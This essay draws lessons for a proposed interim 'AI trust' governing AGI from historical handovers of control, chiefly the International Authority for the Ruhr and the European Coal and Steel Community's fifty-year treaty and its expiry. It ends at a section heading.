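# How control of important technologies has been handed over, and what an AI trust could learn from it

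## What it means to hand over control of a technology

Governments sometimes hold a powerful technology or resource for the benefit of others, either alone or through an organisation they create together by treaty. *Stewardship* means holding and running something important on behalf of others, without being its sole rightful beneficiary. A body that holds a technology in this way must one day give it up, and its founders must then decide to whom, when and on what terms. A *handover* is a lasting transfer of stewardship from one holder to another, by treaty, law, contract or sale.

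Founders can settle the timing at the start with a *sunset clause*, which ends a body or a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. They can also begin with an *interim arrangement*, founding terms that they agree on quickly and must later replace with lasting ones. The former holder may keep a *retained right*, such as a veto or a claim on revenue, long after the formal transfer.

Some people who plan for advanced AI study past handovers because they expect to need one. They envisage an *AI trust*, a body that would temporarily control advanced AI for the benefit of others. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought, argues that if AI progress is fast and concentrated enough, the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do essentially all economically useful intellectual work) could become a world government in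 practice. Designing a good one in advance is very hard, so the note recommends an "explicitly interim and time-bound" arrangement, with lasting terms to follow once people have thought for longer and have AI to help them. The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets the deadline at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes sooner. Such a deadline would commit a future body to a handover, and past cases are the only ones available to study. Both notes draw on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also covers the founding of the United Nations and the voting rules of other international bodies. Forethought presents most of this work as unfinished and does not plan to continue it.

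### Four things that can move

"Control" covers at least four things, which different parties can hold. Legal title is ownership in law, and a state can own a harbour's quays without employing a single pilot. Daily operation is the work of running the harbour, which the state might leave to a contractor on a ten-year lease. The power to set rules extends to prices, access and safety, so a shipping regulator may decide who can dock at a harbour it neither owns nor runs. Income is the money the harbour earns, and a loan agreement can assign it to a bank that has no say in anything else.

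Plans for AI already divide control this way. Forethought's draft treaty would let companies buy equity in the AGI project and earn returns, but only countries could vote.

The division matters because the date when title passes, which is usually when the ceremony is held, may reveal little about who controls the technology. If the old owner keeps the right to write the rules, the new owner may have gained mainly the responsibility for upkeep. A government can also hold title for years after it has stopped making any decisions. Splitting control also makes it harder to know whom to blame. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders cannot work out who contributed what to a result, and so cannot tell who should answer for it. He was writing about large public organisations, but the same problem arises when a technology's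 owner, operator and rule-maker are separate.

### Three destinations, and what "broader" means in each

The new holder may be another government, a group of governments, a company with shareholders, or a non-profit with *multistakeholder* governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society, users and governments govern together. *Privatization* means moving a function or its assets from governments to any non-government body, including a non-profit. Advocates of each kind of holder can say that it broadens control, and they can all be right, because they measure breadth differently.

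When governments take over, we should count the states and, through them, the publics they represent. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) points out that most powerful actors in world politics acquired their power without anyone delegating it to them. International organisations are the exception, because states explicitly gave them their authority and can cut their budgets, sit on their boards and force out their senior officials. Grant and Keohane concede that these organisations are accountable mainly to powerful states, which may not be democratic, and that ordinary citizens have little involvement.

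A share sale broadens ownership, since in principle anybody with money can buy in, from any country. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes wide international shareholding as one element of a scheme for developing AGI inside corporations. But shareholders may all want the same thing, however many there are. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect stockholders to object when a firm gains at the expense of outsiders, because stockholders share an interest in profit. Bostrom's scheme also calls for stronger corporate governance and a framework of responsible development defined by governments. Forethought is more doubtful about the corporate route because nobody has designed company governance to handle political power or tested whether it can. States that turn a treaty organisation into a company sometimes address the same worry by keeping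 a treaty body, called a *residual supervisor*, to see that the company meets its public duties.

A multistakeholder non-profit brings in a wider variety of people. An engineer and a consumer advocate may sit beside officials and executives, and it is hard to say whom each of them represents. According to Grant and Keohane, few non-governmental organisations have clear procedures for answering to anyone except their funders and members. They had mainly campaigning groups such as Greenpeace in mind, and they thought this gap less dangerous in organisations without coercive force or great wealth, though more serious as such groups gain strength. A non-profit that runs infrastructure on which everyone depends is powerful from the start, so their reassurance does not apply to it.

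Grant and Keohane then rank the types. They argue that only multilateral organisations and democratic states consistently answer both to those who gave them power and to a wider circle of critics, peers and publics. They therefore consider multilateral organisations generally more accountable than firms or non-governmental organisations, which is the reverse of what many critics of multilateral organisations assume. If that is right, every privatization begins with a loss of accountability that its designers have to make up for. But the ranking rests on reasoning about types, and the one set of scores that Grant and Keohane cite does not support it. In 2003 the One World Trust rated five multilateral organisations, six firms and seven non-governmental organisations on eight criteria, including member control, complaint procedures and access to information. It found no significant difference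 between the three groups, and each had members near the top and bottom of the list. Eighteen organisations are too few to settle much, but the results suggest that the legal form of the new holder is a poor guide to its accountability, and that one has to look at the particular arrangements.

### Four questions about accountability

In political talk, "accountability" is used to mean openness, fairness, efficiency and good conduct in general. Bovens complains that it has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a much narrower definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in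 the definition. Bovens includes them because, he argues, the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never used, distinguishes giving an account from merely supplying information.

This narrow definition excludes some things that stewards like to offer instead of accountability. Publishing documents gives a forum material to work with but does not guarantee that any forum will scrutinise them. Consulting users before a decision gives them influence over it, whereas accountability in this sense comes afterwards, when somebody has to defend what they did. Grant and Keohane illustrate the difference with the United States constitution, in which the president's veto is a check that can stop an action in advance, and impeachment is a means of accountability for actions already taken. A consortium whose members can block one another's proposals may therefore have strong checks but very little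 accountability.

Put plainly, accountability is the ability of those affected to see what a steward does, to object and get an answer, and to sanction or replace it. That yields four questions to ask about the old holder before a handover and about the new one after it:

- Who can see what the steward does?
- Who can object and get an answer?
- Who can replace it?
- Who receives the gains?

The questions about seeing, objecting and replacing follow the stages in Bovens's definition. Replacement is the most severe consequence, but milder ones also count, such as a funding cut, a court ruling against the holder or the loss of customers. Bovens notes that ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress. The question about gains goes beyond his definition. It is included because a steward is by definition not the only rightful beneficiary, and a holder could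 answer every question and still keep all the money.

Each question begins with "who", and most of the disagreement is about the answer to that part. Grant and Keohane distinguish a participation model, in which the people affected by a decision have the right to judge the decision-maker, from a delegation model, in which that right belongs to whoever entrusted the decision-maker with power. The World Bank would be a different institution if it answered to poor people in borrowing countries, as the participation model implies, rather than to the United States Treasury. Participation has the more obvious democratic appeal, but it is hard to apply to anything of worldwide reach, because there is no defined global public to do the judging. Grant and Keohane remark that if being affected were enough, everyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at the oil producers' cartel.

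An AI trust would probably fall under a variant of delegation called the trustee model. A trustee has discretion, so it can do something unpopular without abusing its power if it stays within its authority and serves the purposes for which it received that authority. A judge, for example, may rightly rule against the government that appointed him. This standard is only as firm as the statement of purpose behind it, and purposes shift. The World Bank's founding articles emphasized post-war reconstruction and private investment, but by 2003 the bank was describing poverty reduction as its overarching goal. If a trustee must hand over control when its work is finished, the ability to reinterpret its purpose also lets it find reasons to delay the handover.

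The answers may not show whether a transfer made things better or worse overall. Bovens judges any arrangement by whether it lets elected bodies control those who act for them, whether it prevents the abuse of concentrated power, and whether it helps an organisation learn from its mistakes. He observes that the European Union's independent agencies seem to do better at preventing abuse of power, because courts and an ombudsman watch them, than at allowing democratic control. A transfer that takes a technology away from one dominant government could easily show the same pattern. Too much scrutiny can also do harm, because heavy control can turn managers into rule-followers who take no initiative.

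### The cases and the limits of learning from them

Five sets of handovers since the Second World War are useful for answering these questions: the coal and steel of Germany's Ruhr district, the satellite organisations Intelsat and Inmarsat, the Panama Canal, the United States government's uranium enrichment business, and the management of internet names and numbers. In each, a government or a consortium held something others depended on and then passed it on, so the situations before and after can be compared. Together they cover all three destinations. They took between a few years and about two decades, which gives some indication of why some transfers are slow. The word "steward" fits some of these holders only loosely, because they had large interests of their own in what they held.

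In all five cases, a handover took place. They leave out holders who kept control and plans that collapsed in negotiation, so they cannot show how likely a planned handover is to happen. Nuclear weapons are an obvious missing case. After 1945, the Baruch Plan would have required nations to surrender dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites one group of researchers who concluded that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

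Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and the cautions she collects from them apply equally to canals and satellites. Researchers can't test what would have happened otherwise, for example by rerunning a privatization on a slower timetable to see whether the public would have done better. A single case is too small a sample to support a general lesson, and the surviving record may be biased. Using five cases helps only slightly when they differ in technology, decade, legal form and motive, because almost any of those differences could explain why one transfer went well and another badly.

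Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful without a close likeness, because they supply concepts, show what fails, and make ambitious proposals thinkable. She counts even the discovery that an old arrangement would not work for AI as a lesson. That last point goes a little too far, since if likeness and unlikeness are both instructive, no comparison can ever fail. The more modest uses seem sound. One completed transfer is enough to prove that a certain clause is possible or to show how a promise failed, but five handovers are too few to support claims about what usually happens.

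Differences between these cases and AI further limit the comparison. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) notes that AGI would have larger benefits and more important military uses than communications satellites, and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments built much of the early satellite technology and had a monopoly on launchers. Forethought thinks the model still applies, partly because the United States needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, which gives them more bargaining power. Private ownership remains a difficulty, because governments in the five cases began with control and had to decide how to give it up, while an AI trust might first have to obtain control from companies. The speed at which AI changes is another difficulty. The Panama Canal was much the same at the end of its twenty-year transfer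 as at the beginning, but people drafting terms for an AI trust could not assume that the technology it held would change so little.

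## The Ruhr: Allied control replaced by a shared community, 1949 to 1953

The Ruhr, a coal and steel district in western Germany, was the core of German heavy industry in the 1940s. Because armies needed steel for almost everything they used, whoever controlled the Ruhr could decide how fast Germany rearmed. But steelworks in France, Belgium and Luxembourg ran partly on Ruhr coal, so after 1945 the Allies could not restrict the district's production without reducing its neighbours' fuel supply.

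For a short time during the war, Allied policy ignored that second problem. The Morgenthau Plan would have stripped the surviving plants within about six months of the end of fighting, closed the mines and put the area under an international security body, according to *De l'Autorité internationale de la Ruhr au plan Schuman* (Ophüls, 1951). Ophüls, an official in the West German justice ministry, adds that the Allies never seriously tried to carry out the plan in the Ruhr. Instead, they capped German steel output at 5.3 million tons, and had almost doubled the cap by the end of 1947.

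France wanted more than a cap. According to CVCE's *The International Authority for the Ruhr*, a history from a Luxembourg archive of European integration, the French Foreign Ministry sought international ownership of the mines and steelworks, and in February 1947 it proposed an international organisation to manage them and distribute their output. It feared rearmament and the return of the big industrial trusts. Britain and the United States wanted the Ruhr to supply Europe's recovery, and they would not help France replace Germany as the continent's leading industrial power. In November 1947 they gave the management of the mines to a German administration, over French protests. Neither country much wanted a regulatory authority. The United States accepted the idea in March 1948 on condition that the authority served the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, and Britain went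 along largely to win French consent to a West German government.

### Powers and votes

Belgium, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949) in London on 28 April 1949, and the Authority began work in Düsseldorf that September. Its main job was to divide the Ruhr's coal, coke and steel between German use and export by setting minimum export quantities. It did not own or run any mines. It had to give the cooperating countries adequate access to these supplies while taking account of Germany's essential needs. It could also order changes to German prices, freight rates, quotas or tariffs that it found discriminatory, demand reports, examine witnesses and inspect company records.

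France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany had three votes each on its Council, and Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had one each. Most decisions needed eight of the fifteen votes, so the three occupying powers, with nine, could carry them by voting together. At first the occupiers controlled twelve votes, exactly the special majority needed to set the rules of procedure, because a joint representative of the occupation authorities cast Germany's three votes as a block. This lasted until the occupiers accepted that a German government had taken on its duties under the agreement. In practice, according to CVCE, a British officer represented Germany during this period.

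Chancellor Konrad Adenauer signed the Petersberg Agreement with the three Allied High Commissioners on 22 November 1949, announcing in it that West Germany would apply to join the Authority. *Overeenkomst tussen Nederland, België, de Verenigde Staten van Amerika, Frankrijk, Luxemburg* (1951), published in the official Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, dates the accession to 16 December. From then on, a German cast the German votes. But only the six original signatories could declare Germany in default, amend the agreement that set up the Authority, or exercise any disarmament powers the Authority later inherited.

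The agreement had no fixed end date. It was to run until a peace settlement for Germany, but while the occupation lasted, the three occupying powers could terminate it after consulting the other signatories. Germany had no vote on when the control would end.

### Why it worked badly

Most Germans regarded the Authority as an arm of the occupation. Ophüls accepted that a coal-rich country should share its coal in a shortage, provided that its neighbours bought from it freely in normal times and cut their own output along with its own in a slump. The London Agreement imposed only the duty to share. Foreign buyers could claim Ruhr coal when it was scarce and shut it out when it was plentiful, which made the district a buffer for other countries' industries. Ophüls was defending government policy in the government's own bulletin, but the agreement's text supports him here, since its article on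 discrimination covers only practices "instituted or permitted by the German authorities".

The Authority also depended on others to enforce its decisions. It sent them to the occupation authorities, who could modify the division of output to fit agreements among themselves. From 1949 the Allied High Commission supervised the West German government and had its own control groups for coal and steel, while a separate Military Security Board handled disarmament. CVCE describes frequent rifts over how the Authority and the Commission should relate to each other. The British preferred to take important questions to the Organisation for European Economic Cooperation (OEEC), the Marshall Plan's European body, where the unanimity rule made their vote essential. The French disliked a council dominated by the British and Americans. Dividing responsibility this way created the problem of many hands.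 A mine manager who lost by an export quota could blame the Council that set it or the Commission that enforced it, and each could blame the other.

Potthoff (1950), in *Ruhrbehörde im Zwielicht*, describes the Council from the inside, having sat on it as a trade union nominee and Germany's deputy representative. German coal and coke sold for an average of 5.46 marks a ton more abroad than at home, because Bonn held domestic prices down to protect the cost of living. A majority of the Council leaned towards abolishing the gap by January 1951, which would have cost West Germany about 100 million marks a year. The German delegation, with British support, persuaded them to reduce it by only 1.09 marks.

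A second quarrel concerned information. All countries receiving Marshall aid had been required to file detailed economic programmes with the OEEC. When that requirement lapsed, some on the Council wanted Germany alone to keep supplying the same material for 1950 to 1952. The Germans refused. After several near-breakdowns, the Council accepted far fewer figures, most of which were already available from the High Commission's control groups. Potthoff read both episodes as signs that the majority would rather compromise than use its votes, and he hoped the Council would become more cooperative. A less favourable reading is that the Council could not get much out of a country determined to resist.

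Changes in the coal market added to the Authority's troubles. Supply eased in the first half of 1950, which weakened the case for rationing exports, and the Council made its first four quarterly allocations unanimously. Then the Korean War brought the shortage back. In the first three quarters of 1951, the other members outvoted the Germans on how much coal Germany had to export, and that autumn the Allies moved the bargaining to their economic advisers in Bonn. CVCE lists the end of the shortage among the Authority's troubles. That is fair for 1950, but the renewed shortage probably did more damage. In December 1951, Ophüls blamed the recent bitterness on the Authority's heavy use of its power over German exports when coal was scarce across Europe.

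German politicians had suggested a remedy before the Authority opened. In a radio address on 1 January 1949 Karl Arnold, who headed the government of North Rhine-Westphalia, proposed a common regime for the heavy industry of Germany, France and the Benelux countries. Adenauer took up the idea and made it a condition for recognising the Authority that its control be extended to the French, Belgian and Luxembourg basins, but his government eventually joined without this. The opposition feared that joining would turn a one-sided regime into a treaty obligation. The government answered that occupation law already bound Germany to the agreement, and that a seat on the Council might help it prevent the worst outcomes.

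### From the Schuman Declaration to the Paris Treaty

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, offered something close to what Adenauer had asked for. *The Schuman Declaration* (French Government, 1950) proposed to place all French and German coal and steel production under a common higher authority, open to other European countries. Governments would appoint its independent members on an equal basis, and its decisions would bind France as well as Germany. *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan* (Acheson, 1950) relayed reports that Jean Monnet, the head of French economic planning, and his group had written the plan within a few weeks, that very few officials had seen it, and that the French cabinet had approved it after a very short discussion.

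The Declaration left the Ruhr Authority in place, and its closing sentence promised that the new body would take the Authority's powers into account for as long as they remained in force. In a note of 3 May, which CVCE lists among its documents, Monnet had already examined how the two might fit together. Ophüls recalls that the signatories were uneasy about scrapping an agreement so soon after making it. During the negotiations they came to accept that two bodies could not both hold formal powers over the same coal, and that rules binding everyone could not coexist with rules that burdened only Germany.

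Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Paris Treaty on 18 April 1951, creating the European Coal and Steel Community for fifty years. The treaty restored the missing duties. In a declared shortage the Community would allocate every member's output, and a court could review the allocation. In normal times members had to drop tariffs and quotas on one another's coal and steel, and in a slump all would have to cut production. The ban on discrimination now covered French iron ore as well as German coal, and buyers as well as sellers. Ophüls expected mines to close in Belgium and France as a result, and the Ruhr to expand.

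Rules that applied equally to every member could still serve to hold one of them back. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (2009), a study of French diplomacy in these years, describes France as determined to limit the competitive advantages of German heavy industry, and the Community as the product of ordinary political bargains. British ministers read the treaty similarly. In the UK Cabinet paper *Schuman Treaty* (1951), dated 28 May, the Foreign Secretary, Herbert Morrison, told his colleagues that the new investment rules would probably be their best long-term safeguard against excessive growth in German steel capacity.

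One of the bargains concerned the old controls. On 10 April 1951, according to the UK Cabinet's *Schuman Plan* (1951), French officials told their allies unofficially that once the treaty was in force they wanted to end the Authority, the High Commission's functions in coal and steel, and the limits on German steelmaking. They meant to tell the West German government before the Allies had discussed the idea. British ministers agreed to talks but asked the French not to reveal that they were ready to give up the controls. The French replied, in effect, that they could not get a German signature otherwise. The British did get the announcement delayed and the letter changed to make clear that it did not commit Britain.

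Schuman's letter reached Adenauer on the day of the signing. CVCE calls it a promise that the Authority would be dissolved by the time a common market existed. France could only promise to press for this, because it was one of three occupying powers and could not end the London Agreement alone. American support made the letter credible. At a meeting of officials on 21 May, the United States fully backed the French position, and the US State Department's *Efforts by the United States to assure the completion and ratification* includes telegrams about the plan from its representatives in Bonn, Paris and London throughout 1951. Britain had to agree or take the blame if the German parliament rejected the treaty.

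### What the Allies gave up and what they kept

Morrison recommended giving up the Authority, the limits on German steel production and capacity, and the lesser functions of the coal and steel control groups. The High Authority, the Community's executive, would take over allocating coal. The steel limits were becoming impossible to enforce. German mills had been producing at annual rates of 12 to 13.3 million tons under a nominal ceiling of 11.1 million, although steel for Western defence did not count towards it. Morrison also admitted that Britain kept at least one of the controls solely for the sake of the French. The main drawback he foresaw was losing some German scrap metal, which British steelmakers needed.

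The controls the Allies kept were more intrusive. In the talks on 21 May, the French confirmed that the Military Security Board would keep controlling the uses of finished steel, the check most directly aimed at weapons (Foreign Office, 1951). The High Commission would also finish reorganising the industry under its Law 27, a measure of 16 May 1950 for breaking up concentrations of ownership in German coal and steel. Until that was done, the Allied control groups could still block investments by the existing companies, to protect foreign owners and make sure the break-up was completed. In instructions attached to *Protokoll über den Entwurf eines Abkommens zur Beendigung des Abkommens* (1951), the Allies stated that the instructions did not limit the High Commission's powers under Law 27.

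Law 27 mattered because the treaty's equal rules would apply to whatever companies existed when the market opened. In February 1951 the American High Commissioner, John McCloy, told Adenauer that if Ruhr steel firms kept their own coal mines, they could expand in a shortage while a lack of coal held back everyone else in Europe. He said he agreed with the French that this contradicted the plan's basic premise. The Allies also wanted to end the single agency that sold all Ruhr coal. German unions fought to preserve it, and smaller companies did not fully replace it until the spring of 1953. The Community treated its members as equals, but the occupiers had first reorganised German industry, and no comparable law applied to French firms.

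### When the Authority ended

Histories give at least four dates for the Authority's end, from December 1951 to early 1953. The texts in Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen Nederland, België, de Verenigde Staten van Amerika, Frankrijk, Luxemburg* (1953) make it possible to sort them out. In a protocol of 19 October 1951, the six signatories of the London Agreement approved a draft termination agreement and undertook to sign it once the Paris Treaty was in force. The German government's bulletin printed the protocol on 22 December, which may be why CVCE dates the end of the Ruhr statute to 21 December 1951. The statute did not end then, because the protocol only committed the signatories to sign the termination agreement later.

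The ambassadors dated their signatures on the termination agreement 25 July 1952, two days after the Paris Treaty took effect. CVCE also gives the date as 27 May 1952, but the Treaty was not yet in force then, and the publication CVCE cites for the text in *Agreement relating to the suspension of the activities of the International Authority* (1952) dates from 20 March 1952, so it cannot record a signing in May. Some sources give 25 June 1952, which looks like a slip for July. The agreement closed the Authority in stages.

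| What the Authority did | What ended it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting foreign owners, and reserve powers over disarmament, ownership and management | Entry into force of the Paris Treaty | July 1952 |
| Dividing output between German use and export | The High Authority's assumption of its own allocation powers | After the High Authority took office on 10 August 1952 |
| Acting against discriminatory practices | Opening of the common market for coal | 10 February 1953 |
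| The London Agreement as a whole | Opening of the common market for coal | 10 February 1953 |

The correct date for the legal end is therefore 10 February 1953, with an exception only for winding up the office.

The staging prevented a gap in control. Under the *Convention containing the Transitional Provisions*, which accompanied the Paris Treaty, governments kept exercising each function until the High Authority notified them that it was ready to take over. The termination agreement linked the Ruhr Authority's remaining functions to the same timetable, so the High Authority decided when the Ruhr Authority stopped, and the Ruhr Authority had no say. The High Authority's own time was also limited. It had to put the price-equalising measures for coal in place within six months of its establishment, and it met that deadline to the day. Only the Council of Ministers could have granted more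 time.

Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tot oprichting van de Europese Gemeenschap voor Kolen en Staal* (1953) shows how the institutions took shape in the meantime. The governments chose eight members of the High Authority, including Monnet as president and Potthoff, who had spent the previous years on the Ruhr Council. Those eight elected a ninth. The Council of Ministers and a parliamentary Assembly first met in September 1952. The Court did not publish its rules of procedure until 7 March 1953, so for 25 days after the coal market opened nobody could appeal against the High Authority's decisions. The drafters had foreseen this and suspended the collection of fines until appeals were possible.

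Before this arrangement, Germany's government could object at a hearing, but the foreign governments that had accused it also judged the case. Under the arrangement, it helped choose the executive, sat in the Council of Ministers and could go to court, and the inspectors who examined German books could also examine French ones.

### Did the Allies give up anything they valued?

A sceptic could say that they did not. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, wrote in May 1950 that the Ruhr control had been "honored more in the breach than in the observance". By 1951 the British doubted that the Germans would carry out the Authority's decisions for much longer. News agencies reported that year that West Germany might leave the Authority, and that Britain wanted the scrap it had been promised before it would agree to abolish the Authority. These dispatches are listed in the Fondation Jean Monnet's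 *Autorité internationale de la Ruhr*. On this view, the Allies replaced a system that was failing with one that worked, and the British were glad to escape the resentment the old one caused.

Much of this is true of Britain, but less so of France. Schuman made his offer in May 1950, when the Council was still reaching unanimous decisions and coal was plentiful. The worst fights came afterwards, and the Authority's last months were troubled partly because everyone knew a replacement was coming. Its end was not certain either, since in September 1950 Potthoff still thought it might survive as a pure security body and even inherit controls from the High Commission. In exchange, France also placed its own mines and steelworks under a new authority it could not command, which it did not need to do just to get rid of a failing committee.

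Even so, France replaced one form of influence over German industry with another that it expected to last longer. The Ruhr is good evidence that a government will give up a weakening control when a firmer one is ready and the other side won't sign unless the old one ends. It offers little evidence that governments give up controls that still work, since the Allies kept Law 27 and the checks on military uses of steel.

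## The Coal and Steel Community's fifty-year term and its end in 2002

Unlike the Ruhr Authority, the European Coal and Steel Community that replaced it had an end date from the start. Article 97 of the Paris Treaty set its term at fifty years from entry into force. The treaty took effect on 23 July 1952 and expired, without extension, on 23 July 2002. Few bodies with real power over governments have begun with a sunset clause and then closed on the appointed date.

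The drafters gave up little by limiting the treaty to fifty years. Pescatore, a former judge of the Community's court, recalls in *The ECSC Treaty, origin and model of European unification* (2002) that people regarded fifty years as "almost an eternity" when the treaty was new. The treaty was a long-term arrangement, with a hundred articles of detailed rules and an expiry date that most of its signatories would not live to see.

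### How the powers moved before the date

In 1952 the High Authority had powers that no later European executive has matched. According to De Feo (2015), in *A History of Budgetary Powers and Politics in the EU*, it could impose a levy on coal and steel production, and needed the Council of Ministers' agreement only for a rate above 1 per cent. It could also borrow on the capital markets, lend the money to companies, and fine firms that disobeyed it. The parliamentary Assembly had no formal say over the levy. After its members complained in 1955 that nobody had told them about a change in the rate, the High Authority began to inform them in advance and later to consult them.

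Early in the fifty-year term, in 1957, the six member states signed the Treaty of Rome, which created the Coal and Steel Community's successor, the European Economic Community. The new community had a common market for the rest of the economy and no end date. Pescatore, who saw the negotiations at first hand, explains that a plan for a European Defence Community had recently collapsed, which left the Coal and Steel Community as the only working model. The negotiators borrowed its four institutions and much of its expertise. The High Authority watched the negotiations from a distance and feared for its own rights and privileges.

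It had some reason to worry, because the negotiators copied the Coal and Steel Community's structure but left out much of its power. The Paris Treaty made the High Authority responsible for attaining the treaty's objectives. Some negotiators proposed the same duty for the new Community's executive, the Commission, but the others firmly refused. The Commission would propose laws and carry out what the Council decided. The new Community did not receive the levy or the power to borrow for industry.

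The next step was the Merger Treaty, which took effect on 1 July 1967. It combined the executives of the Coal and Steel Community, the Economic Community and Euratom (the atomic energy community) into a single Commission, and their three councils into one. The three Communities already shared a court and an assembly. The High Authority ceased to exist, 35 years before its treaty expired. Only the Consultative Committee, in which producers, workers, consumers and dealers advised on coal and steel, stayed separate.

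From then on, the same Commission applied two treaties, which gave it different powers. The Council made the rules for most industries, but the Commission could still make many of the rules for coal and steel itself. Edward Leigh, a junior British trade minister, described the surviving powers in a House of Commons debate (Hansard, *European Coal and Steel Community*, 1991). The Commission could regulate production and capacity in a "manifest crisis", and companies still had to notify it of their investment plans. By then, even the Commission accepted that its crisis powers had largely outlived their usefulness.

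The industries had changed too. In 1952 coal supplied most of Europe's energy and steel was scarce. By 2002, Pescatore observed, both industries needed state aid to survive. The powers left in the treaty were strong, but they covered industries that no longer determined whether a country could rearm.

### Why the governments let the treaty lapse

In 1991 the Commission set out three options for the twelve member states. They could extend the treaty beyond 2002, with or without amendments. They could end it early and put coal and steel under the Economic Community's ordinary rules. Or they could let it expire and use the remaining decade to prepare.

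Britain wanted to end the treaty at once. Leigh argued that coal and steel were no longer special cases and that the levy put European producers at a disadvantage. But ending the treaty early required the Council to agree unanimously and every national parliament to ratify the decision, which he thought unlikely. In a written answer that June, also in Hansard, he accepted the Commission's conclusion that the treaty should run to its scheduled end, provided that the Commission applied it less strictly.

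The Consultative Committee wanted more of the old regime to survive. CORDIS's *ECSC views on the future of the ECSC Treaty* reports that the committee voted 49 to 1, with 11 abstentions, to ask that the treaty stay in force as a separate instrument until 2002 and that its essential elements be maintained. The committee's members had the most to lose, since the treaty gave them a committee of their own and imposed a levy that paid for research and for helping redundant workers into new jobs.

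The great advantage of letting the treaty expire was that nobody had to agree to it. A government that wanted it to end sooner or last longer would have had to persuade all the others. The European Commission's *ECSC financial report 1999* (2001) describes a wide-ranging debate followed by a fairly quick decision to keep to the date. In 1992 the Commission proposed bringing coal and steel under the general treaty gradually, which it called "phasing in", and planned to end the old Community's spending by 2002.

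### Running down the levy and the loans

The levy had been shrinking for decades. De Feo records a rate of 0.9 per cent in July 1953 and 0.2 per cent ten years later. It was hard to abolish because it supported the Community's lending. The Community's first loan, $100 million from the United States government in 1954, financed industrial investment and workers' housing, and lending was among its main activities for the next half-century. It could pass on cheap credit because lenders trusted it, partly for the large reserves it had built up from the levy.

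By 1991 those reserves stood at about 750 million ecus, the accounting unit that preceded the euro. Leigh wanted to spend them on the coal and steel industries during the treaty's remaining years, so that the levy could fall and then disappear. He said the European Investment Bank could take over the lending. The Commission later reasoned in a similar way that less lending would require smaller reserves, and that the money released could replace income from the levy. European Voice (1996), a Brussels newspaper, described the Community as already handing over responsibilities to other European bodies.

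The reserves did not run out, however. In September 2000 the European Commission estimated that assets of about €1.6 billion would remain at expiry. That figure may cover more than the 1991 one did, but either way a large sum would be left and would need an owner.

### The money that was left

The treaty contained no instructions for what should follow its expiry, and the member states had to arrange the transition to the general treaty themselves, according to *The End of the ECSC*, a legal study by Ubertazzi (2004). In the *Decision of the Representatives of the Governments of the Member States* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 2002), the governments took the view that ownership of the Community's money would revert to them, so they could have divided it up.

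They chose to give up that claim. Pappalardo's *The expiry of the ECSC Treaty* reports that in June 1997 national leaders meeting in Amsterdam asked the Commission for proposals to spend the income from the reserves on coal and steel research, as the European Parliament and the Consultative Committee had wished. A protocol to the Treaty of Nice, signed in February 2001, then provided that all the Coal and Steel Community's assets and liabilities would pass to the European Community (formerly the Economic Community) on 24 July 2002. The net assets would back a new Research Fund for Coal and Steel.

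Despite a decade of preparation, the successor did not yet have legal title to the assets when the Paris Treaty expired. Irish voters had rejected the Nice Treaty in June 2001, and it was still not in force. The governments had foreseen this gap and decided on 27 February 2002 that the Commission would manage the assets "on behalf of the Member States" until the transfer could take place. To wind up old loans, the European institutions would keep the powers they had held under the expired treaty. The Nice Treaty took effect on 1 February 2003, and the Council adopted three implementing decisions the same day, as Agence Europe's *Council adopts three decisions addressing post-ECSC* (2003) reports. Official texts now date the transfer to 24 July 2002, but for the first six months the Commission was managing the assets for the fifteen governments.

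Under the fund's original design, the Commission would preserve the capital and spend only the income, with 72.8 per cent going to steel research and 27.2 per cent to coal. Agence Europe's *Commission ready for post-ECSC* (2002) put the expected interest at €60 million a year, with more than €43 million going to steel.

Low interest rates eventually made this design unworkable. The assets could no longer earn the fund's annual allocation, which had reached €111 million. After losses in 2022 and 2023, the Commission sold assets to pay for all of the 2024 and 2025 research rounds. In a December 2025 proposal, reproduced in the Estonian government file *Söe- ja teraseühenduse fondi nõukogu otsused* (Riigikantselei, 2026), the Commission estimated that €647 million would remain unallocated at the end of 2026. It suggested spending €200 million a year and finishing in 2030.

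The member states preferred to go more slowly. Their *Council Decision laying down the measures necessary for the implementation of Protocol* (Council of the European Union, 2026) allows up to €120 million a year from 2027 to 2033 and puts whatever is left into a final allocation for 2034. The European Parliament consented on 16 June 2026 by 602 votes to 47, according to its summary, *Financial consequences of the expiry of the ECSC Treaty and Research Fund* (European Parliament). *Council of the EU publishes overhaul of Research Fund for Coal*, from the metal traders' association EUROMETAL, puts total spending under the reform at around €800 million.

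The Commission still manages the money. It must publish separate accounts each year, and Parliament, the Council and the European Court of Auditors have the same powers to check them as they do for the general budget. The Commission expects the old Community to have no remaining debts or claims from August 2027, by which time the liquidation would have taken 25 years. Part of the coal share now pays for research into reusing closed mines.

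This is a fairly good result in terms of who receives the gains. Coal and steel producers had paid the levy, and the proceeds went to research in their industries, although the governments could have kept them. Workers did less well. The levy had also paid for retraining and resettlement, which the research fund does not cover. The Consultative Committee, where workers had sat beside producers, closed on 27 June 2002, and the general Economic and Social Committee took over its work, as Pappalardo records.

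### Did the end date force a decision?

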